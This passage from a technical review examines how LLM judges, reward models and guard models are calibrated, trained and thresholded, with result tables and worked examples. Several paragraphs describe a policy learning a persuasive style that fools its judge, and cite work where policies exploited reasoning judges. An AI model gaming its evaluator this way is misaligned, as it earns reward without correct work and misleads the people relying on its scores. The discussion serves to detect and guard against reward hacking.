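*Calibrate, Don't Curate* gives the most specific advice on this, but its numbers are hard to trust. The study combined many judges' verdicts and corrected the combined score with each kind of curve. On JudgeBench, the log loss after beta calibration was 0.567 with 20 labels and 0.018 with 30. The paper therefore recommends beta calibration, with a light penalty that keeps the curve near the original scores, and Platt scaling as the fallback. It says isotonic regression and beta calibration without the penalty overfit.

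But beta calibration also raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 74.1 to 99.9 per cent. A rising curve can only move the cut-off between the two verdicts, so it shouldn't turn a mediocre panel of judges into a nearly perfect one. Isotonic regression had a log loss of 0.001 on held-out pairs, the lowest value the paper's rounding of probabilities allowed. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because an overfitted curve should do badly on new data. Both results would make sense if nearly every pair had the same label, perhaps because the data always listed the better answer first. A curve could then output almost 1 every time, whatever the judges' scores. The paper also reports two different log losses for Platt scaling on JudgeBench, 1.230 in one table and 0.012 in another. The sudden improvement at 30 labels may therefore not be evidence of how calibration works on ordinary data.

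Sampling error is a rougher but safer guide. If about half of the answers are correct, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 labels and 1.6 points with 1,000. A hundred labels can therefore be enough to fit a temperature or a Platt curve, because these methods use all the labels to estimate one or two numbers. An isotonic curve with ten steps would have only about ten labels per step, giving each step a standard error of up to 16 points.

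Results in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) fit this estimate. They put a scalar reward model's scores for single answers through a sigmoid and got values around 0.90 where only 47 per cent of the answers were correct, with an ECE of 0.455. A correction fitted on 100 labels reduced the ECE to 0.073. The Brier score was still 0.217, compared with 0.249 for a judge that gave every answer 0.47, so the corrected scores did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

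### Correcting with more than the score

A curve gives the same correction to every answer with the same score. The judge's rationale may show that two such answers deserve different corrections. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, leave the judge unchanged and convert its rationale into an embedding φ, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For a comparison of two answers, they then fit

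probability that people prefer the first = σ( w · φ + a · logit(p) + b )

where p is the judge's own probability and w is a list of fitted weights. If every weight in w is zero, this is Platt scaling. For single answers, one of their judges uses ordinary linear regression on the embedding and the judge's score to predict the human rating.

This method fits one weight for each number in the embedding, so it needs more data than fitting a Platt curve. Sahoo and colleagues used between 6,800 and 83,900 training examples per dataset and penalised large weights. Their corrected judges consistently predicted the labels better than the original judges, and fitting them was about ten times faster than fine-tuning. However, the labels in two of the four datasets were synthetic or came from GPT-4 instead of people.

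Radharapu and colleagues read the judge's internal state instead of its text. They fitted a linear probe, which works like the added layer in a scalar reward model but predicts whether the judge's verdict is correct. They chose the probe's weights to minimise the Brier score and left the judge unchanged. States from the middle layers gave the best-calibrated results.

The probes were trained on PPE, a benchmark that contains both human preferences and questions with known answers, then tested on two other benchmarks. The table gives the ECE for three of the judges.

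| Judge | Confidence from | PPE, known answers | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, Llama 8B | Judge's statement | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.007 |
| J1, Llama 8B | Probe | 0.069 | 0.135 | 0.190 |
| J1, Llama 70B | Judge's statement | 0.074 | 0.155 | 0.078 |
| J1, Llama 70B | Probe | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 32B, prompted | Judge's statement | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B, prompted | Probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

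The probes were better calibrated than stated confidence on JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench. RewardBench is the easier test, and the probes were trained on harder material, so their estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues argue that low estimates are useful where a wrong approval could do serious harm, as with medical advice, but a developer who read the probe's 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance would be wrong on easy questions. The probe needs about a tenth as much computing as sampling ten verdicts, but it requires access to the judge's internals and may need refitting whenever the developer retrains the judge.

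A judge can be calibrated on average and still be biased. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 60 per cent chance of being better in each of 1,000 pairs, and people prefer the first answer in 600 of them. In half of the pairs the first answer is longer, and people prefer it 45 per cent of the time. In the other half they prefer it 75 per cent of the time. A single correction curve would leave the scores unchanged, because 60 per cent is right overall. Correcting each half separately would change the score to 45 per cent when the first answer is longer and 75 per cent otherwise. The judge would then pick the second answer whenever the first is longer, and its accuracy would rise from 60 to 65 per cent.

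*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to many groups at once, an approach called multicalibration. The developer doesn't have to list the groups, because an algorithm uses the judge's score and a compressed description of how the two answers differ to find regions where the score is systematically too high or too low. The paper tested the method, CaLLM, on five sets of answer pairs, with an open 30-billion-parameter model as the judge.

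The paper reports calibration error separately for groups defined by the answers' order, length and model family. CaLLM reduced the uncorrected judge's median error by 64 per cent for order, 60 per cent for length and 46 per cent for model family. Methods designed for one bias reduced it by at most 36, 22 and 31 per cent respectively. CaLLM also had lower errors than single-curve corrections in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average.

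These corrections use a lot of labels. On a safety dataset with 74,000 pairs, CaLLM cut the length error to 5.6 per cent, compared with 19.2 per cent for the best alternative. Specifying which answer was longer roughly halved the error again. On MT-Bench, with only 709 pairs, the order error was still 12.5 per cent even with the same kind of information. CaLLM also treats the human labels as the truth, so if the raters favoured long answers too much, the judge would learn to do the same.

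### Training the judge to state the right probability

An early remedy was to limit the judge's confidence. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a language model reason about which of two answers was less harmful. Its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6 before using them as training labels. This avoids extreme labels but discards most of the judge's information, since probabilities of 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.6.

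Later work trains the judge to predict how people would vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tried two ways of doing this for pairwise judges. In the first, ten raters compare each pair, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to write the share who preferred the second answer. In the second, each pair has only one rater, and reinforcement learning gives the judge a reward based on the Brier score:

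reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the probability that the judge writes, and y is 1 if the rater preferred the second answer and 0 if not. A judgment without a readable number gets a reward of 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when p equals the true share of raters who prefer the second answer, even though the judge sees at most one vote per pair. Li and colleagues also tried the log score as the reward.

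Both approaches had a budget of 50,000 votes. Fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The table compares the results with those of two cheaper options.

| Method | ECE, Gemma-2-9B | Brier score, Gemma-2-9B | ECE, Qwen-2.5-7B | Brier score, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
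| Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Log-score reward | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Brier reward | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.110 |

The Brier reward gave the best Brier score on both models, but on Gemma temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE and required fitting only one number. Training's advantage was mostly that it improved the judges' choices. Agreement with the majority vote rose from 81 to 87 per cent on Gemma and from 74 to 86 per cent on Qwen, which no rescaling could have achieved. Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen picked the same answer in both orders 65 per cent of the time when Li and colleagues read its token probabilities, and 90 per cent after training with the Brier reward.

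Li and colleagues conclude that many single votes are more useful than a few well-measured shares. This is plausible because the judge sees ten times as many pairs. But the comparison also switches from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, so it can't show which change helped.

The larger weakness is that Gemini-2.5-Flash cast the votes rather than people, playing randomly chosen personas that may disagree about different things than real people do. On a separate set of pairs, each labelled by three human experts, the Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73 per cent of the time. This supports the judge's verdicts but doesn't test whether a score of 0.7 matches a 70-to-30 split among people.

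### Training a policy on calibrated scores

All these tests use answers that were already written. During reinforcement learning the answers change, and training rewards the policy for producing ones that the judge overrates. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI measured calibration during training, using one of the company's own models as the judge. They chose maths problems so that they could check every score against an answer key without influencing the reward.

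The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.8-27B. It reads a problem, an answer, a question asking whether the final answer is correct, and the two possible replies. A trained output layer gives each reply a probability, and the judge writes no text. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the question twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and average the two probabilities to cancel position bias. They then apply a Platt curve with a slope of 1.036 and an offset of −0.556. If the judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.86 in one order and 0.80 in the other, the average is 0.83, which has log-odds of 1.586. The reward is then σ(1.036 × 1.586 − 0.556), or 0.75.

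They fitted the curve on 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems and then froze it. (The figure of about a hundred labels in the paper's abstract comes from its offline tests.) Four older models, including GPT-4o-mini, had written those answers, so the judge's calibration had to carry over to a policy whose answers were not in the fitting data.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which trained for 100 steps on 5,584 problems with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Five models went through the same test, and only the reward differed between the four training runs:

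| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 72.8% | 863 |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The random reward is an important control because Qwen models have sometimes improved at maths even when their rewards were meaningless. Here it had almost no effect, so the gain of 4.6 points came from the judge. Training with the judge worked as well as training with the answer key, an error-free reward, even though the judge saw no reference answers. Answers became longer in both of these runs. Without the answer-key run, a developer might have taken the extra length as a sign that the policy was gaming the judge.

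The token-probability judge used the same Qwen base model, prompt, averaging and calibration data as the decision model, but took its scores from the probabilities of the option letters. Over the 25,600 answers that each policy generated during training, this judge had an ECE of 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the decision model. The decision model's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. If the policy had been learning to exploit the decision model's errors, the average reward would have risen towards the true accuracy and then exceeded it.

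This is good evidence that a frozen correction can survive a short training run, but weaker evidence that calibration improves training. The policy trained with the decision model finished 1.3 points ahead of the one trained with token probabilities, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one run. Re-evaluating a single checkpoint moved its score by about a point. No run used the decision model's raw probabilities. The fitted slope is close to 1, so the curve mostly shifts the logits, and it never changes which answer in a group scores highest. The raw probabilities might therefore have trained the policy just as well.

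One reason for the small difference is that the policy got all eight answers right or all eight wrong in 57 per cent of the groups, where even a perfect judge provides no training signal. In groups with exactly one correct answer, the decision model ranked it first 59 per cent of the time and the token-probability judge 52 per cent.

### Harder problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. An answer key gives no signal when all eight answers are wrong, so they added partial credit. The judge reads the solution split into n steps and gives a probability q(k) that the first error is in step k, and q(none) that there is no error. The expected share of the solution that comes before the first error is

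progress = q(none) + Σ q(k) · (k − 1) / n

Suppose a solution has five steps, and the judge puts 0.1 on no error, 0.6 on step 3 and 0.3 on step 5. Progress is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 2/5 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.58. If p is the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct, the reward is

reward = p + (1 − p) · 0.5 · progress

With p at 0.2, this solution gets 0.43.

The judge does seem to find real errors. When the policy restarted failed solutions from just before the step the judge flagged, it reached the right answer 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent when it restarted from just after that step. Randomly chosen steps showed no such difference.

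But the calibration didn't last. The judge's average probability was 0.28, while only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1 per cent on MATH500 after 50 steps, compared with 75.3 for a policy trained on the answer key. That gap is within the noise, though the policy trained on the answer key was also more accurate on the training problems. The best result, 75.7 per cent, came from using the answer key for correct answers and the judge's partial credit for wrong ones.

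The change in difficulty explains at least part of the miscalibration. In the labelled answers behind the Platt curve, 36 per cent were correct. In the first experiment the policy was right more often than that, and the judge's probabilities were slightly too low. On the hard problems it was right less often, and they were too high. If the judge's evidence is just as strong on the new problems, the remedy is to change the offset by the difference between the logits of the two rates:

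change in offset = logit(0.17) − logit(0.36) = −1.59 + 0.58 = −1.01

A score of 0.5 should then become σ(−1.01), or 0.27. By the same reasoning, the probes that were too conservative on RewardBench would need a higher offset.

A new offset might not be enough, because the judge was also worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on the hard problems. It scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 89 per cent of the time on those problems, compared with 96 per cent on the full training set. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the curve on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they haven't tried this in training. When they refitted it on 100 labelled programs for coding tasks, the ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.090. That is still poor, perhaps because a judge that only reads a program can't identify every case in which the program would fail.

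### When the policy changes what a score means

Difficulty can change without anyone gaming the judge, but a policy can also shift towards answers that the judge overrates, which is harder to repair. Suppose 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are ordinary ones, of which 85 per cent are correct. The other 10 per cent use a persuasive style that fools the judge, and only 35 per cent of those are correct. In total, 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80 per cent are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated at that score. If the policy learns that the persuasive style is an easier way to reach 0.8 and uses it in half of its answers at that score, only 60 per cent of the answers scored 0.8 will be correct.

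Refitting the curve on new labels would change the 0.8 to 0.6, which would make the score calibrated again. But both kinds of answer would still get the same reward, so training would not steer the policy away from the persuasive style. A correction fitted separately to each group, like CaLLM's, could distinguish the two kinds if the labels contained enough examples. Otherwise the developer has to retrain the judge.

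Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no such shift, but their setting made one less likely. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy, the run was short, and a wrong final answer to a maths problem is hard to pass off as right to a model that can probably solve the problem itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied reasoning judges on tasks with no answer key, and found that policies did learn to exploit judges that had looked accurate on ordinary answers. Measuring the judges' calibration before training would not have revealed this problem.

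A developer therefore needs to keep labelling new answers from the current policy during training. A modest number of labels can be enough if the aim is only to detect a problem. On the hard maths problems, 100 labels would have measured the true accuracy of 17 per cent with a standard error of just under 4 points, enough to show that an average score of 0.28 was too high. With 25 labels, the standard error would have been 7.5 points, and the gap could have been due to chance.

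The developer should include more high-scoring answers in those 100 labels than a random sample would, because training is making such answers more common. If one answer in ten scores above 0.9, a random sample contains only about ten of them. Labelling 50 high-scoring answers and 50 from the rest would test the top of the scale much better. The developer then has to weight each group by its share of all answers before refitting the curve, or the new curve will be wrong for the answers as a whole.

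## What changes when the score measures safety?

A judge that scores safety is usually called a guard model. It estimates whether a user's request or a chatbot's answer is harmful. Developers use the score to block the text, send it to a person or train another model. Harmful texts are rare in ordinary use, and missing one can be far worse than a false alarm, so developers need to handle a safety score of 0.9 more carefully than a quality score of 0.9.

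### How a guard model gives a number

Most guard models write a verdict, and the score is the probability of the "unsafe" token. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) writes "safe" or "unsafe", then names a category of harm if the text is unsafe. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) answers yes or no when asked whether a text breaks a rule, and its score is the probability of "yes".

A guard model that can only label text "safe" or "unsafe" has no label for text that one platform would allow and another would ban. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model that adds a middle label, "controversial". Developers can count this label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows how that choice affects the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

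| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, which has strict labels | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| ToxicChat, which has permissive labels | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The Qwen team looked for controversial examples by training models on different mixes of safe and unsafe text and finding cases where the models disagreed. The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples made a guard more permissive. A calibrated guard should behave this way, because twice as many safe examples halve the odds of "unsafe", which lowers a borderline score of 0.6 to 0.43. A guard's score therefore depends partly on how common unsafe text was in its training data.

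OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that read a developer's policy along with the text, reason about both and give a label. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model, but a calibration curve fitted under one policy may be inaccurate under another. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was 46.3 per cent accurate on OpenAI's test with several policies, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples do better on complex tasks.

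A third kind of score measures harm as a cost, separately from helpfulness. Safe RLHF (2023) trains one scalar model for each. For the cost model, annotators pick the more harmful of two answers and also label each answer as harmful or harmless. The labels set the zero point, which comparisons alone can't do, so a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless. The policy then learns to be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays below a limit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes later methods, such as SACPO, that add a safety constraint to DPO.

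### Preference pairs for guard models

The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard with ordinary SFT, but some newer guards add DPO. *DT-Guard* (2026) uses it only on hard examples, where the guard's own outputs include both right and wrong verdicts. The paper argues that DPO suits cases where the guard can find the right answer but doesn't do so consistently. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a guard that checks the reasoning of models that handle images, comes closer to training in rounds. After SFT and one round of DPO, it has a second on examples that people had carefully labelled and examples that it had misjudged.

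For general-purpose judges, such as the one Trivedi and colleagues trained, the evidence about safety often comes only from the safety questions in a broader benchmark. A benchmark like RewardBench only tests whether the judge picks the better of two answers. A filter has to judge one text at a time, and RewardBench doesn't measure how often the judge would miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one in that setting. DPO can push scores towards 0 or 1 most directly in guards that write only a label, so a developer who needs a threshold should check such a guard's calibration again after DPO.

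### Training a chatbot on safety scores

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used safety scores to choose DPO pairs for two Japanese language models. Each model wrote four answers to every prompt, and gpt-oss-120b rated them. Most prompts got a helpfulness rating from 1 to 10, but those from a safety dataset got a safety rating from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fully safe and highly appropriate |
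| 4 | Safe, with minor issues unrelated to safety |
| 3 | Safe but not useful, or with major issues unrelated to safety |
| 2 | Minor or moderate safety violation |
| 1 | Severe safety violation |

The highest-rated answer became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one, as long as the chosen answer was rated at least 4 and the rejected answer at least 1 point lower. Seven combinations of ratings pass this test. In three of them (5 over 4, 5 over 3 and 4 over 3), both answers are safe, so the pair trains the model to be more useful but doesn't train it to avoid harm. These pairs do help the model learn not to refuse everything, because a safe but useless refusal gets a 3. A developer who wants every pair to be about harm could require the rejected answer to be rated 1 or 2.

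The safety dataset supplied 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, less than 1 per cent. The reported safety results compare the finished models with other developers' models, so they don't show what the safety pairs contributed.

The Qwen team's experiments show why a safety score shouldn't be the only reward. The team trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. They then tried a hybrid reward, the score from a helpfulness model capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals, so that an unsafe answer scored low however helpful it was. The table gives the results with the model's thinking mode off.

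| Reward | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Most of the test prompts were harmful, so refusing them isn't wrong in itself, but the hybrid policy rarely refused and was still nearly as safe by WildGuard's measure. The other judge flagged about seven times as many of that policy's answers as unsafe as WildGuard did, so the estimate of how many unsafe answers remain depends on the judge.

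### Are guard models calibrated?

In the first large study of this question, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found them poorly calibrated. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of each guard's confidence in its verdict, so an unsafe probability of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence in "safe". The corrections they tried included temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on a single small dataset, XSTest, and contextual calibration, which needs no labels. Contextual calibration divides the guard's probabilities by the ones it gives to a blank text, which should cancel any built-in bias towards one verdict. The table gives average ECEs for four of the guards.

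| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 |
| Llama Guard, answers | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Llama Guard 3, answers | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| WildGuard, answers | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| MD-Judge, answers | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 |

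Neither correction solved the problem, and both worsened the calibration of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard for answers. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the text. On answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 when Llama 2 wrote the answers and 0.494 when Solar did. A developer who replaces the chatbot may therefore need to recalibrate the guard. On the jailbreak prompts themselves, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8 but an ECE of 0.349.

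One experiment suggests a cause. Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced the chatbot's answers with blanks, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 still gave "safe" an average probability of only 0.16 when the user's request was unsafe, compared with 0.63 when the request was safe. It was therefore partly scoring the request instead of the answer.

Later studies have had more success with recalibration. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four guards on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. A single temperature cut the general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of material. That match probably explains much of the difference from the earlier study, although the models were different too. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026),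 a guard that writes only a label had an ECE of 0.043 before correction and 0.015 after temperature scaling.

Changing how the guard is trained can help as well. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training for robustness to rewording lowered the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40 per cent, though the 8-billion-parameter version was still at 0.23 or more. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, turned the question around. Their guard estimates how likely the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and how likely it would be if its label were "safe":

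score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The sigmoid of this score is the probability that the text is unsafe. Every word of the text affects the score, so the guard should be less likely to react to one alarming phrase. The guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard.

Good calibration doesn't make a guard safe to use. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54 per cent of the harmful texts.

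### When harm is rare

Suppose a guard catches 95 per cent of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 texts divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are right, which is about 4.5 per cent. In general, if r is the share of texts that are harmful, d the share of those that the guard catches and f the share of harmless texts that it flags, then

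share of flags that are right = r · d / ( r · d + (1 − r) · f )

A calibrated score changes in the same way. Suppose a developer calibrated the guard on data that was half harmful, as in *Safety-Flag*, and a text gets a score of 0.9. On that data, the odds of harm are 9 to 1. In real traffic, the odds before reading the text are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the new odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. On the logit scale, this changes the offset by −6.9, the same kind of correction that the judge of hard maths problems needed. The sigmoid that Lek and colleagues use also assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so it would need this correction too.

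In this traffic, a text with an uncorrected score of 0.999 has an even chance of being harmful. That score rounds to exactly 1 in bfloat16, so it is better to store the logit. The problem is more serious for guards that reason before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8 per cent of such a guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When the threshold was set to allow a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful texts.

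The correction for the harm rate is exact only if nothing else differs between the benchmark and real use. Benchmarks often include harmless requests that look dangerous, and ordinary users send fewer of these, so false alarms may be less common in practice. But attackers can make harmful texts harder to recognise than those in the benchmark.

The guard in the example would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent for half of its flags to be right, and small benchmarks can't show whether it meets that threshold. *Safety-Flag* has about 700 harmless texts, so even a guard with no false alarms on them could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.4 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval).

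A second check on the flagged texts helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first guard's. With a second guard that has the same error rates, 69 per cent of the texts flagged by both would be harmful, and the pair would still catch 90 per cent of the harmful texts. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold should follow from the costs of the two errors. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when

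p · cost of a miss > (1 − p) · cost of a false alarm

which means that the developer should flag the text if

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/101, or 0.99 per cent, chance of harm. The text with an uncorrected score of 0.9 has a 0.9 per cent chance of being harmful, so it falls just below the threshold, which is 0.91 on the uncorrected scale. A developer who kept the common default of 0.5 on that scale would be treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be right for instructions for building a weapon but not for mild insults, so different kinds of harm need different thresholds.

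The costs also determine which guard to use. Hu compares models by their average cost per text:

cost = (1 − r) · false-alarm rate + r · λ · miss rate

Here λ is the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2 per cent of the harmless texts and missed 7.5 per cent of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8 per cent and missed 54.1 per cent. If those rates held in traffic where 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, Gemma would be the better choice only if λ was above about 370. Below about 210, both would be worse than no guard, because their false alarms would do more harm than the models prevented. A stricter threshold for flagging might make either model worth using, but only if the model's scores separate the worst texts from the rest.

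Many systems add a third option and send doubtful texts to a person. In Hu's tests, handing over the half of the texts with the lowest confidence reduced Gemma's error rate from 17.3 per cent to 8.4 per cent on the rest. OLMo's was still 24.7 per cent, because it was confident about many of its mistakes. The amount of work left for people also matters. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a small guard with and without a training loss for calibration. Without that loss, the guard did well on the texts it decided itself, but it would have sent most texts for review.

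Another option is to train a separate model to estimate whether the guard's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) found that such models ranked verdicts well on unfamiliar datasets, but their ECE was at best 0.206. They can therefore help decide which texts a person should read first, but their probabilities are not accurate enough for the cost rule.

### What an average hides

A developer who reports only an average safety score can miss the failures that matter most. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues tested their models on AnswerCarefully, a set of 336 Japanese safety questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The larger model averaged 3.70 out of 5. If the ratings mean the same as those used in training, very different models could get this average:

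| | Rated 4 | Rated 3 | Rated 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Model B | 90% | 0% | 10% | 3.7 |

Model A never gives a harmful answer. Model B gives a severely harmful one to about 34 of the 336 questions.

The training rubric tells the judge to give an answer a 1 or a 2 if any part of it is unsafe, however good the rest is. This stops the good parts of an answer from offsetting an unsafe part, but averaging over answers still lets safe answers offset a harmful one. A limit on the average cost, as in Safe RLHF, has the same weakness. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Counting every harmless answer as 0 would stop safe answers from offsetting the harmful one.

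It is therefore better to report the share of severe violations separately, with its uncertainty. Even if a model gave no severely harmful answers to the 336 questions, its true rate on similar questions could be as high as 0.9 per cent.
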